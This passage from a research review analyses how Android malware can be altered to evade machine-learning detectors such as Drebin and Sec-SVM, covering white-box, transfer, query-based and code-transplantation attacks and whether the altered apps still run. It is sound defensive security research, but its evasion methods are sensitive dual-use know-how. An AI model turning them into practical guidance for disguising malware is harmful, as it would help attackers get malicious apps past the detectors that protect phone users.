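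The mimicry attacker, who estimates each weight from how often the feature occurs in malware and in benign apps, needed more changes than the other two attackers. But after many changes, this attack made malware look more like benign apps than the white-box attack did, even without removing any manifest features.

Demontis and colleagues therefore concede that no learning method can separate malware from benign apps if their features are the same. When a malicious app and a benign app have identical feature lists, any detector that uses only those lists must give them the same score. If all malware had the same distribution of feature lists as benign apps, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would catch only 1% of malware. Demontis and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to design features that are harder to manipulate.

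Their evidence that mimicry comes close to this limit is less direct. They compared the share of features present in each of Drebin's eight feature sets, averaged over many apps. Two groups of apps can match on these averages but contain different combinations of features. The attack also chose features one at a time, so it could produce combinations that no benign app has. A linear detector can't use such combinations as evidence because it only adds up weights, but a nonlinear one might.

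### Why attacks transfer between detectors

The surrogate attack works because detectors trained on different apps learn similar weights. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) examined when an attack designed for one detector also succeeds against another. They trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 30,000 Drebin apps, using 5,000 selected features. The detectors were linear and nonlinear SVMs, logistic and ridge regression, neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees). They trained a simple and a complex version of each type, mostly by strengthening or weakening the regularisation.

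The attacker added up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps and never queried the target. Demontis and colleagues measured how many apps got past the target at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Their analysis identifies three influences on the result:

- The first is how sharply the target's score responds to changes. For a linear detector and an attacker limited to a number of changes, this is the largest absolute weight, which is what Sec-SVM caps.
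- The second is how closely the surrogate and the target agree on which changes help. For two linear detectors, one can measure this by the cosine of the angle between their weights.
- The third is how much the surrogate would change if the attacker trained it on other data. An attack that exploits a quirk of one training set is unlikely to work elsewhere.

An attacker can choose the wrong feature if the surrogate and the target rank features differently, even when their weights are similar overall. Suppose the attacker can add one of two benign features, whose weights are −2 and −1 in the surrogate but −1 and −2 in the target. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is 0.8. The attacker adds the first feature, which lowers the target's score by 1, while a white-box attacker would add the second and lower it by 2. If the target gave both features a weight of −1.5, either choice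 would lower the score by the same amount.

Strong regularisation made the targets harder to evade in white-box attacks. It also made the surrogates better, because simpler detectors are more stable and tend to agree more closely with a range of targets. In the same comparison on handwritten digits, surrogates trained on a fifth of the data still transferred about as well. The Drebin tests confirmed the main findings, and the difference between the simple and complex versions was statistically significant for every type of detector tested this way.

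Random forests resisted attacks much better on Drebin than on digits. The attack on digits slightly altered nearly every pixel and so affected every tree. The attack on Drebin altered only a few features, and many trees used none of them. This resembles the protection a linear detector gets from spreading its weight across features, although a forest isn't a single weighted sum.

The study didn't test Sec-SVM, but it raises doubts about retraining as a countermeasure. These attackers succeeded without querying the target or seeing the apps it was trained on. Frequent retraining would make an old copy of the weights less useful, but an attacker could train a new surrogate whenever the defender retrained.

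### Obfuscation that doesn't target the detector

Demontis and colleagues also tested malware processed with DexGuard, a commercial tool that developers use to protect legitimate apps from being copied or analysed. DexGuard makes many changes to the code, but they are not chosen to lower a detector's score. The researchers took about 1,500 malicious apps from two other collections and processed each in seven ways, using four techniques separately and three combinations of them, which gave about 10,500 samples.

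| Technique | What it changes | Effect on Drebin's features |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Names of the app's own classes and functions, and of some components | Small, because system functions keep their names |
| String encryption | Text stored in the code | Tends to hide network addresses |
| Reflection | The way the code calls functions | Small, because the names of system functions remain visible |
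| Class encryption | Most of the app's own code | Hides many calls to system functions |

Even with these changes, the detection rate at 1% false positives never fell below 90%. Class encryption lowered detection the most, but it left the manifest mostly intact, so the detectors could still use information from it. Sec-SVM and the averaged SVM performed about equally well. The ordinary SVM and the manifest-only variant usually detected less malware.

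Spreading the weight therefore seems to help a little when features disappear for reasons unrelated to the detector. The manifest-only variant probably had a lower detection rate because it is weaker on ordinary malware, since DexGuard hardly changed the features it used. The results may somewhat overstate the performance of all the detectors. Some of the malicious apps were also in the Drebin collection, so a detector could have been trained on the original version of an app and then tested on the obfuscated one.

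Stronger tools can hide nearly all of an app's code until it runs, which could defeat any detector that reads the app without running it. Demontis and colleagues left these tools out because the problem lies in the features rather than in how the detector weights them.

### The cost on unmodified malware

Sec-SVM lost little detection in 2017 partly because the rule for choosing its limits gave little weight to security, and so avoided limits that would have made it catch much less ordinary malware. In the later test on apps from 2017 and 2018, the loss was 21 percentage points (69% detection against 90%).

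These figures don't show how much malware detection Sec-SVM would lose at the same false positive rate, because both detectors flagged every app that scored above zero, regardless of the share of benign apps this included. Limiting the weights changes the scores of both benign and malicious apps, so a threshold of zero can be stricter in one detector than in the other. If Sec-SVM also raised fewer false alarms, its operator could lower the threshold and catch some of the malware it missed.

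The 2% limit on the loss in AUC also doesn't rule out a large drop in detection at the low false positive rates that matter in practice. If Sec-SVM's detection rate were 21 points lower at every false positive rate below 10% and unchanged above that, its AUC would fall by only about 0.02.

Better evidence comes from Melis and colleagues, who compared detectors at a 1% false positive rate on the Drebin collection, from 2010 to 2012, and on a newer set of 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. The newer malware was harder to recognise. Typically, 4 to 10 antivirus scanners flagged it, compared with 30 to 35 for the older malware. Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the other detectors on both datasets.

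At a fixed false positive rate, bounding the weights reduced detection performance only slightly, both in the 2017 study and in this one. The 21-point gap shows that a badly chosen cap or threshold can reduce it much more, but it isn't an estimate of the loss from bounded weights in general.

Melis and colleagues repeated the white-box attack, allowing the attacker only to add features. Sec-SVM was again the most robust detector, and evading it took more than 20 additions on average. The earlier figure of fifteen was the number of changes that brought the detection rate down to 60%, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

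### Do even explanations predict robustness?

Simulating attacks on a nonlinear detector can take thousands of steps for each app, so Melis and colleagues asked whether they could test robustness more quickly by using the detector's explanations of its decisions. For a linear detector, an explanation lists how much each feature in the app contributes to the score. If a few features account for most of the score, the detector may be easy to evade.

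They tested Drebin's linear SVM, Sec-SVM, a nonlinear SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression. For each app, they measured how evenly the explanation was spread over the features, using both Kolcz and Teo's shares and the ratio E. They compared this evenness with a robustness score averaged over attacks of increasing size. The score is 1 if the detector's loss on the attacked app stays at zero, and it falls towards 0 as the loss grows.

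The table gives the correlation between robustness and the evenness measure based on Kolcz and Teo's shares. The explanations come from integrated gradients, a method that adds up each feature's influence as the app goes from having no features to having all its features. For a linear detector, this gives exactly the weights of the features present.

| Detector | Apps from 2010–2012 | Apps from 2014–2016 |
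|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Evenness correlated strongly with robustness for the nonlinear SVM but much more weakly for most linear detectors, especially on the newer apps. A correlation of 0.46 means evenness accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in robustness. Melis and colleagues write that all the correlations on the newer apps are significant at the 1% level, but in their table the correlation for ridge regression, 0.18, is significant only at the 10% level.

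The correlations in the table compare apps within one detector, so they indicate which malware is harder to disguise, not which detector is safer. Melis and colleagues also compared detectors, and again found a strong connection between average evenness and the average detection rate under attacks of 1 to 50 additions. That comparison is more useful to a designer, but it involved only five kinds of detector, one of which had weight limits meant to make it both even and robust.

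Two of their examples show that a more even explanation does not always mean the attacker needs more changes. For an app from the FakeInstaller family, Sec-SVM's explanation had an evenness of 73%, and the attacker needed 31 additions. For an app from the Plankton family, the evenness was 63%, but the attacker needed 39 additions. The reported shares imply that the Plankton app had about 204 features and the FakeInstaller app about 43. An app with more features can reach a higher score under the same cap on weights, which then takes more changes to lower.

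The simplest kind of explanation, the slope of the score with respect to each feature, was no use for showing which apps are more robust. In a linear detector, the slopes are the weights, so they are the same for every app. For the nonlinear SVM, the correlation was 0.04 on the older apps and −0.78 on the newer ones.

Using evenness as a shortcut also saves little computation for linear detectors. If the attacker can change each feature separately, making the most effective changes first gives the exact minimum number of changes for any app, and calculating it takes little more than a sort and a running total. Evenness is more useful for nonlinear detectors, where finding the minimum is much harder.

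## Can an attacker who knows the model still build a working app that evades it?

An attacker who knows the model can still build a working app that evades it, at least when the model is Sec-SVM. In two studies, researchers used the trained weights to alter real malicious apps, and every app their tools managed to alter evaded the detector. Sec-SVM forced them to change more features than Drebin's ordinary SVM did. The amount of extra work this requires is disputed, because a single edit to an app can change many features at once.

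### One edit can change many features

Suppose an attacker wants a malicious app to contain a web address that is common in benign apps. One way is code transplantation, which copies a piece of a benign app containing that address into the malicious one, along with the code that piece depends on. This also adds every system call and component name in the copied code. The features added besides the address are called side-effect features.

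If every weight lies between −k and k and no edit changes more than m features, one edit can lower the score by at most m·k. The basic guarantee for real edits is therefore

number of edits > f(x) / (m·k)

The cap limits k, but nothing in training limits m.

In the earlier example, a malicious app scores 2.0 under a weight cap of 0.25, so an attacker must change at least nine features. But adding one block of benign code can bring in twelve new features, each with a weight of −0.25. That single edit lowers the score by 3.0, to −1.0, and the app gets through.

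Real blocks can lower the score by less. If the same block also carries three suspicious features of weight 0.25, the score ends at −0.25, which is still low enough to evade the detector. But if the malicious app already contains two of the twelve benign features, the block adds only ten new ones, and the score ends at 0.25. The detector then catches the app, so a block that works on one piece of malware can fail on another.

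Overlap between blocks can also lead a greedy attacker to choose the wrong ones. Suppose an app scores 3.0. Blocks A and B contain the same features, and either would lower the score by 2.0. Block C contains different features and would lower it by 1.5. An attacker who ranks the blocks once and adds the top two would choose A and B, which leaves the score at 1.0 because B adds no new features. Adding A and C would lower it to −0.5.

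The original guarantee still holds. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an evasive app can exist only if an evasive list of features exists under the same constraints, so the app must still differ from the original in more than f(x)/k features. They also proved that an attacker who can set any feature to any value without changing the others can turn every evasive list into a real app. Most attackers can do this for some but not all evasive lists, and the two studies tested attackers with very different levels of this ability.

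### Transplanting code from benign apps

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked Drebin's SVM and Sec-SVM by transplanting code from benign apps into malware. They only added code, and they placed it behind conditions that are never true so that it would not run and interfere with the malware. For each of the 500 most benign features, they collected up to five pieces of code. They inserted each piece into a nearly empty app to see which features came with it, and threw out any piece whose suspicious features outweighed its benign ones.

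For each malicious app, they then ranked the pieces by how much the features the app lacked would lower its score, and added pieces until the score was low enough. In early trials the pieces had added a conspicuous number of permissions, so they allowed each piece at most one new permission and none that Android classes as dangerous.

The collection held 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps, and the researchers trained the detectors on a random two thirds of it. They tested the attacks on each detector using only malware it had caught. The low-confidence attack only had to bring an app's score below zero, while the high-confidence attack had to bring it within the middle half of benign apps' scores.

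| Detector | Version | Apps altered without a tool error | Share of those that evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin's SVM | Low confidence | 89.5% | 100% |
| Drebin's SVM | High confidence | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Low confidence | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | High confidence | 73.3% | 100% |

The third column matters because the 100% success rate excludes apps on which the transplantation software crashed. That software was built on FlowDroid, a research program for analysing Android code, which among other problems could not write out some large apps. Pierazzi and colleagues regard these errors as bugs that do not limit the attack in theory. That seems fair, but an attacker using the same software would have succeeded on only 73% to 90% of the malware.

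The errors were also more common against Sec-SVM, by 9 percentage points in the low-confidence version and 12 in the high-confidence version. The most likely reason is that evading Sec-SVM took more transplanted code, which gave the software more chances to fail, although the difference may also reflect the different sets of apps the two detectors had caught. Bounding the weights therefore made evasion somewhat harder for this attacker, but better software could remove most of the added difficulty.

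Altering an app took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than about 33 minutes. Nearly all of that time was spent rewriting the code rather than choosing the pieces.

Evading Sec-SVM did require adding more features than evading the ordinary SVM. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that this no longer matters once the attacker is editing real apps, and that the 2017 evaluation overestimated the defence because it measured effort in features. To support this, they compared general statistics of the altered apps with those of benign ones. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM tended to have higher values, but the vast majority stayed within the normal range for benign apps. They also differed little from the apps that evaded the ordinary SVM.

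They call this comparison qualitative, and it suggests only indirectly that an analyst wouldn't notice the extra code. The higher error rate suggests that there was some extra work, but a count of the pieces transplanted into each app would be a better measure of it.

An extended version of the study, published in a journal in 2025, again concludes that both detectors can be evaded. It describes the data as 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018 and adds experiments on adversarial training, in which the defender trains the detector on attacked samples. The kind of sample seems to matter. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) found that retraining on altered feature lists helped detectors little or not at all against attacks on real apps. The gap between these detectors and ones retrained on apps that had actually been altered could reach 96%. Retraining on one attack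 that altered real apps sometimes helped against other such attacks.

### Precise edits

*DroidBreaker* (June 2026) found that an attacker with a real app does not need many more changes than the feature-space minimum, which is surprising if feature lists are a poor guide to real apps. Four of its eight authors, including Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari, had also worked on Sec-SVM.

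Their attack adds or hides individual elements of an app, such as a permission, a system call or a web address, and is designed to leave the rest unchanged. They trained Drebin's SVM and Sec-SVM on 89,335 apps from 2014 to 2017, with 10,000 features each, and attacked 100 malicious apps that the detectors had caught. The attacker could change at most 50 features. For comparison, they attacked the same detectors with Pierazzi and colleagues' method, after repairing its code, and with a feature-space attack that edited only the list of features.

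| Attack | Average features changed, Drebin's SVM | Average features changed, Sec-SVM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature list only | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Precise edits to real apps | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Transplantation, as planned by the attacker | 5.0 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Transplantation, as measured in the finished apps | 20.7 | 26.6 | 1.3 |

All of these attacks evaded both detectors every time. The precise edits needed no more feature changes than the attack on the list, so on these apps an attacker who had to produce a real file could still match the feature-space minimum.

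The two rows for transplantation differ because the attacker's plan covers the features in the copied code but not those in the code it depends on, which FlowDroid imports later. These imports added about 16 features against the ordinary SVM and about 13 against Sec-SVM. Adding two such similar numbers lowers the ratio from 2.7 to 1.3, however the weights are distributed, so the 1.3 reflects the tool's clumsiness. The ratio of 6.2 is a better measure of the detectors, and it is fairly close to the 7.5 in the 2017 tests. It may understate the difference between them, since the attack on the ordinary SVM already changed only one feature, the minimum possible.

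The precise attack depends on knowing in advance which features each edit will change. Pierazzi and colleagues had considered this infeasible in general. Drebin's features, though, are mostly names that appear in the app, so simple string matching was enough to work out the effects. The attacker can then add up the weights of all the features an edit changes and rank the edits by that total. *DroidBreaker* gives a small example in which an attacker who looked only at single weights would start by hiding the most suspicious feature. That edit gains nothing, because it also adds another suspicious feature that cancels the benefit.

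Both sides of the dispute over feature counts are partly right. When the attacker transplants code, the number of changed features is a poor measure of the work involved. The finished apps had an average of 913.5 altered components and were 24% larger, mostly because of code the attacker didn't need. With precise edits, the average was 8.6 altered components, so counting features, components or edits gives roughly the same number, and evading Sec-SVM does take about six times as many. But a sixfold increase is still small for a program that makes the edits automatically, and the altered apps were only 0.17% larger than the originals.

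Whether a sixfold increase in required edits protects anyone depends on how likely each edit is to break the app. Suppose every edit had an independent 5% chance of breaking it. An attacker who needs one edit would have a working app 95% of the time, one who needs six would succeed 74% of the time, and one who needs fifteen would succeed 46% of the time. If edits almost never broke the app, all three would almost always succeed.

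### Why the counts differ between studies

The average of 6.2 looks low beside earlier figures for Sec-SVM.

| Study | Apps from | What the attacker could do | What the figure counts | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demontis and colleagues | 2010–2012 | Add or remove single features | Changes that cut detection to 60% | 15 |
| Melis and colleagues | 2010–2012 and 2014–2016 | Add single features | Average needed to evade | More than 20 |
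| Pierazzi and colleagues | 2017–2018 | Transplant code | Average needed to evade | More than 50 |
| *DroidBreaker* | 2014–2018 | Add or hide single elements | Average needed to evade | 6.2 |
| *DroidBreaker* | 2014–2018 | Transplant code | Average in the finished apps | 26.6 |

Some of the differences between the figures come from how they are defined, but accounting for the definition of the 2017 figure widens the gap. The 2017 detector still caught 60% of the malware after fifteen changes, so more than half of the apps needed more than fifteen changes to evade it. The median app in that test therefore needed at least twice as many changes as the average app in 2026.

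The cap is a more likely cause, since the studies used different methods and data to set their caps. *DroidBreaker* doesn't state its cap, so it is unclear how much of the difference the cap explains.

The number of changes an attacker needs also depends on the threshold and the stopping rule, which determine how far the score has to fall. If each weight is capped at 0.25, an app that scores 1.0 needs at least five changes to get below zero and thirteen to get below −2. An attacker who aims for a safely benign score therefore needs many more changes than one who stops at the boundary, and the difference grows as the cap gets tighter.

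Finally, the attackers had different options. The Sec-SVM of 2017 had tighter limits on the weights of benign features, so an attacker who could only add features would have lacked the most useful changes. This disadvantage is smaller when the limits are the same for benign and malicious features, although the attacker may still run out of good additions.

Comparing Sec-SVM with the ordinary SVM within one study avoids most of these problems. Even then, the ratio depends on the attack, ranging from 1.3 to 6.2 on the same 100 apps.

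### Do the altered apps still run?

An app that evades the detector but crashes on the victim's phone is no use to the attacker. For a long time, researchers rarely tested whether their altered apps still worked. *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS* (Berger, Dvir and Hajaj, 2022) surveys attacks published from 2012 onwards and lists more than a dozen without such a test, including the 2017 Sec-SVM study. It reports that Pierazzi and colleagues did install and run their apps.

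*DroidBreaker* applied three increasingly strict tests to the altered apps. The first checked only that the app could be packaged and installed. For the second, the researchers ran the app on a real phone for four minutes while a program worked through its screens, then looked for fatal errors in the phone's log. For the third, they recorded the app's calls to sensitive system functions and checked that the altered version called every function the original had called. They ran the first test on every app and the other two on a random sample of 50.

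| Attack | Installs | Runs without fatal errors | Makes the same calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise edits | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Transplantation, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Transplantation, first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Transplantation, second repair | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

In 100 attempts, the original transplantation code produced only four apps against Drebin's SVM and none against Sec-SVM, because it couldn't handle the form of the condition that guards the inserted code. After that was fixed, the software could produce all 100 apps, and they all installed, but all 50 in the sample failed when started. FlowDroid had copied in pieces of Android with invalid settings, which the phone rejected. The second repair removed those pieces.

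ADE is a 2020 attack that also adds and hides individual elements. It failed to produce any app from the new malware, so the researchers tested 50 altered apps that its creators had published, and 30 of them crashed.

For the twice-repaired transplantation attack, the table in *DroidBreaker* gives 32 working apps out of 50 (64%), but the text gives 38 (76%). Nothing else in the paper shows which is right, but both rates are well below the 92% for precise edits.

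Despite these results, the apps Pierazzi and colleagues made in their own study may have worked. They had started theirs on an emulator, which they described as a basic check that could not explore every path through an app. The transplantation code was very sensitive to the versions of the Android tools used with it, and the researchers who ran the re-test had to contact its creators and try several configurations. Apps that failed on a phone with Android 11 may have run on an emulator from the time of the original study. The re-test does establish that installing successfully is almost no evidence that an app works.

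In the third test, a missing call is weaker evidence of damage than a crash, since an app may behave differently on a second run. The researchers tried to prevent this by exploring the screens in the same order each time. They traced the four failures among their own apps to other causes. Two apps broke even when unpacked and repackaged without changes, and the recording software missed part of the code in the other two.

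If that is right, none of the precise edits broke any app in the sample, and the invented 5% risk per edit is far too high. The sample gives no sign of extra risk from the additional edits, but it can't rule out a small one because it mixed apps altered against Drebin's SVM with apps altered against Sec-SVM.

A defender could still try to make such edits harder by cleaning up apps before extracting features. Pierazzi and colleagues criticised attacks that insert isolated system calls, because the rest of the program never uses the results and an analysis tool could strip them out. They made their own inserted code look as if it might run. *DroidBreaker* argues that a realistic attack doesn't need to do this, because no machine-learning malware detector performs such cleaning and unreachable code is hard to find reliably. It also suggests that precise edits could use the same disguises. A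 detector that filtered out the simplest insertions would test that claim, and might push attackers back towards inserting larger pieces of code, a method with which the repaired attack lost between a quarter and a third of its apps.

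## Does bounding help against an attacker who can only query the detector?

Bounding the weights helps against some attackers who can only query the detector, but not against the most effective ones. In the two most recent studies, from 2026, the best attacks evaded Sec-SVM at least 95% of the time with no more than 20 queries. They evaded an ordinary SVM about as often. Bounding helped when each query tested only a small change and the attacker chose the changes poorly.

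### From counting features to counting queries

A black-box attacker who sees the score keeps the changes that lower it and drops the others. An attacker who sees only the verdict modifies the app repeatedly until the verdict changes.

*Efficient Query-Based Attack against ML-Based Android Malware Detection under Zero Knowledge Setting* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2023) measures an attacker's effort by the number of queries, because commercial services charge for them and a defender is more likely to notice someone who sends many. *EvadeDroid* (Bostani and Moonsamy, 2021) notes that a detector may also block queries that look suspicious.

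But a limit on queries is not a limit on features, since the attacker can change any number of features between one query and the next. The earlier bound for real edits applies here too, with queries in place of edits. If the attacker changes at most m features per query, the number of queries q must satisfy

q > f(x) / (m·k)

If a malicious app scores 2.0 and weights are capped at k = 0.25, an attacker who changes one feature per query needs at least nine queries, but one who changes ten at a time may need only one. The attacker doesn't have to find out which features helped. If 100 features copied from benign apps lower the score by an average of 0.03 each, they lower it by 3.0 in total, which is enough to evade the detector.

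This explains why the Android attacks below need far fewer queries than those on spam filters. Lowd and Meek's search took a median of more than 100,000 queries because it tried to keep the number of changed words close to the minimum. The Android attacks use at most 40 queries but often change hundreds of features.

### Borrowing from benign apps

Bostani and Moonsamy's attack, EvadeDroid, adds pieces of code from benign apps to malware. It takes the pieces from apps whose low-level instructions resemble those of malware, tries them in random order, and uses the detector's output to decide which to keep. It works whether the detector returns scores or only verdicts, and the attacker doesn't need to know which features the detector uses.

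In tests on 1,000 malicious apps, EvadeDroid evaded Drebin 89% of the time and Sec-SVM 85% of the time, using between one and nine queries. Its success rates against three other detectors ranged from 80% to 95%, so Sec-SVM was not unusually hard to evade.

AdvDroidZero, the attack by He and colleagues, chooses from 492 alterations. Some add entries to the manifest, and others copy whole components from 100 benign apps. Copying a background service added an average of 175 classes and 873 functions. AdvDroidZero groups similar alterations, so if one lowers the score, the attack becomes more likely to try others like it.

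AdvDroidZero works only if the attacker can see a score from the detector. Ping He and colleagues consider this realistic because VirusTotal reports how many of its scanners flag a file, and an attacker can use that count as a score.

Drebin was trained on apps from 2016 and 2017, and the attacks altered malware from 2018 to evade it. The table compares AdvDroidZero with an attack that picks from the same alterations at random.

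| Queries allowed | AdvDroidZero | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 39% |
| 20 | 80% | 62% |
| 30 | 87% | 85% |
| 40 | 100% | 90% |

Choosing alterations at random did nearly as well with 30 queries, so much of the attack's success came from the alterations themselves. The percentages probably leave out apps that the software failed to alter. In a separate run on 100 apps with a limit of 40 queries, AdvDroidZero produced 74 that evaded Drebin, taking an average of nine queries and about four minutes per app.

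### Drebin and Sec-SVM under the same query attacks

Sec-SVM was not among the four main targets in that study, but *DroidBreaker* later ran AdvDroidZero against both Sec-SVM and Drebin. It also tested its own query attack, which makes the same kind of precise edits as the paper's white-box attack. The query attack uses its first six queries to measure how strongly each of six kinds of component affects the score, then runs a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful sets of edits.

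Both attacks had access to the detector's score and could make up to 40 queries per app. The precise attack could apply up to 300 edits. The researchers attacked 100 malicious apps from each of two datasets. The older dataset, also used in the white-box tests, had malware from 2018. For the newer one, they trained the detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and attacked malware from 2020 to 2022. The detectors used all the available features, not just 10,000.

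The table gives the share of apps that evaded each detector. The figures in brackets are adjusted for apps that no longer worked.

| Attack | Queries allowed | Drebin, older apps | Sec-SVM, older apps | Drebin, newer apps | Sec-SVM, newer apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise edits | 10 | 94% (86%) | 96% (88%) | 95% (87%) | 95% (87%) |
| Precise edits | 40 | 94% (86%) | 96% (88%) | 96% (88%) | 95% (87%) |
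| AdvDroidZero | 10 | 65% (37%) | 76% (43%) | 10% (6%) | 15% (8%) |
| AdvDroidZero | 20 | 80% (46%) | 85% (48%) | 16% (9%) | 29% (16%) |
| AdvDroidZero | 30 | 82% (47%) | 88% (50%) | 27% (15%) | 31% (18%) |
| AdvDroidZero | 40 | 84% (48%) | 89% (51%) | 31% (18%) | 33% (19%) |

Sec-SVM did better than Drebin in only one row, by one percentage point. With 100 apps per test, differences of a few points may be due to chance. The choice of dataset affected AdvDroidZero's success rate much more. After 40 queries, its success rate against Drebin was 84% on the older apps and 31% on the newer ones.

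A difference in strictness doesn't explain Sec-SVM's poor results. Judging by their precision and recall, Sec-SVM and Drebin flagged almost the same share of benign apps in the older dataset, while Sec-SVM flagged more than twice as large a share as Drebin in the newer one. A stricter detector should be harder to evade, so this difference should have helped Sec-SVM on the newer apps.

*DroidBreaker* adjusts each success rate by multiplying it by the share of altered apps that passed its strictest functionality test. That share was 92% for the precise edits and 56% for AdvDroidZero, although AdvDroidZero's adjusted figures are more consistent with a share of about 57%.

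This adjustment is rough because it applies one rate per attack to all detectors and both datasets, based on a random sample of 50 altered apps. If evading Sec-SVM took more alterations and so broke more apps, the adjusted figures would not reflect that. The figures may also be too low for the precise edits, because the researchers traced the failures in their sample to causes other than the edits.

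### Why the cap made no difference

Sec-SVM may force an attacker to make six changes instead of one, but this does not hinder an attacker who makes hundreds anyway. The white-box attack in the same study needed to change an average of only 6.2 features to evade Sec-SVM, while the query attack could make 300 edits. Averaged over all the detectors tested, the query attack altered 337 components per app in the older dataset and 328 in the newer one. AdvDroidZero altered 3,817 and 9,317.

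An app that scores 2.0 gets through if 300 edits lower its score by an average of just over 0.0067 each. A cap of 0.25 on the effect of any single edit is far too high to prevent this.

Spreading weight evenly could make a query-only attack easier. When a few features hold most of the weight, most of the features an attacker adds blindly do almost nothing, but when the weight is spread out, almost every benign feature helps a little. In the spam tests, the evenly weighted SpamAssassin filter likewise lost its advantage when the attacker didn't know which features mattered most. The same effect may explain why AdvDroidZero evaded Sec-SVM slightly more often than Drebin, though the difference could also be due to chance.

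The precise attack also succeeded too often to reveal much about the cap. It reached a success rate of 94% to 96% within ten queries, six of which it used for the initial measurements. Extra queries hardly changed the results, so a real difference between the detectors might not have shown up.

### When each query tests less

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that Sec-SVM had an advantage, but only against weaker attacks. Sec-SVM's weights had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The attackers saw only the detector's verdicts and had 20 queries per app. They could add pieces of code from benign apps, and each piece changed only a few features.

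They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 or 2022 and ran the attacks with malware from the following year. To make the comparison fair, they used only malware that all seven detectors in the study had caught. In the tests below, the attacker also had a surrogate of the same type as the target, trained on a separate half of the data.

They used reinforcement learning to train their own attack on the surrogate to choose which piece of code to add next and when to query the detector. They compared it with four other attacks, including the greedy method from Pierazzi and colleagues' transplantation attack, which here ranks the pieces by their effect on the surrogate's score.

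| Attack | Evaded the ordinary SVM | Evaded Sec-SVM | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned attack | 99.1% | 98.2% | 0.9 |
| Greedy choice using the surrogate | 99.1% | 98.7% | 0.4 |
| EvadeDroid | 84.0% | 73.5% | 10.5 |
| AdvDroidZero | 73.5% | 53.6% | 19.9 |
| Random choice | 74.2% | 54.3% | 19.9 |

The figures are averages over three feature sets and ten random splits. The margins of error for AdvDroidZero and random choice are about four percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain differences of almost 20 points. The pattern also held when McFadden and colleagues counted an app as malware only if at least four antivirus scanners flagged it, instead of two. With the stricter threshold, Sec-SVM reduced the success of the three weaker attacks by 7 to 17 points, while the two strongest evaded both detectors every time.

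The way the attacks use their queries probably explains much of this. In these tests, EvadeDroid and AdvDroidZero submitted the app after each alteration, so 20 queries allowed at most 20 alterations. Each alteration was small, so the query limit also restricted how many features the attacks could change, and a cap on weights can help when that number is small. The cap also prevents an attack from finding, by chance, a feature with a very negative weight.

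The two strongest attacks depended less on luck because they had already used the surrogate to find which pieces were useful. Hiding the score didn't stop them either. The learned attack needed only verdicts from the real detector and evaded Sec-SVM almost every time.

AdvDroidZero did slightly better against Sec-SVM than against the ordinary SVM in one study and much worse in the other. In the first study, the attack used the real detector's scores, had up to 40 queries and copied whole components. In the second, it had to use the surrogate's scores, with 20 queries and smaller changes. The studies also used different apps and may have used different weight caps.

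The 98.2% is close to a best case for the attacker, whose surrogate was the same type as the detector. When McFadden and colleagues included surrogates of other types, with other features or from another year, the learned attack's average success over all seven detectors fell from 96.6% to 78.8%. They calculated how each piece of code would change the feature list but didn't test whether the altered apps ran, so these rates could be lower if some apps broke.

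### Adding retraining to the cap

McFadden and colleagues also retrained the detectors on malware altered by their attacks, then tested the detectors against white-box versions of those attacks, which are harder to resist than query attacks. After 15 rounds of retraining on samples from the learned attack, that attack evaded the ordinary SVM 9.8% of the time and Sec-SVM 8.9%, so the cap added almost nothing to the protection from retraining.

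Bounding the weights made a large difference after retraining on samples from the greedy attack, which are less varied. The learned attack then evaded the ordinary SVM 99.9% of the time but Sec-SVM only 48.4% of the time. Bounding may therefore be a useful backup when the defender's retraining samples don't cover the attacks the detector will face.

Retraining on the learned attack's samples also reduced Sec-SVM's accuracy more than the ordinary SVM's. In the first month of testing, Sec-SVM's F1 score fell from 78.7 to 60.8, while the ordinary SVM's fell from 81.7 to 73.7. The protection also depended on the attacker using pieces of code that the defender had used in retraining. In another test, the defender could retrain with only half of the pieces. When the attacker could use all of them, the learned attack's average success over the seven detectors rose from 8.7% to 91.3%.

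### What a fair test of the cap would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of the cap, researchers would train the same detector in the same way with different caps. They would set each version to the same false positive rate and attack it with the same malware samples. The attacker would always have the same surrogate, the same available alterations and the same kind of answer from the detector.

The test would also limit queries and feature changes separately. For example, it could allow 40 queries throughout but limit the attacker to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 300 feature changes. If capping the weights works as the basic guarantee suggests, a tighter cap should help most when few changes are allowed and less as that limit rises, provided it doesn't also shrink the malware's scores. The researchers would have to check whether the altered apps still work at each change limit, since a single average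 could hide a higher failure rate among apps with more changes.

A low limit on changes is realistic only if attackers have a reason to make few changes. They had little reason to in *DroidBreaker*, where hundreds of precise edits made the apps only 0.65% larger on average and caused no crashes in the sample tested.

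## How does Sec-SVM compare with later detectors on a shared test?

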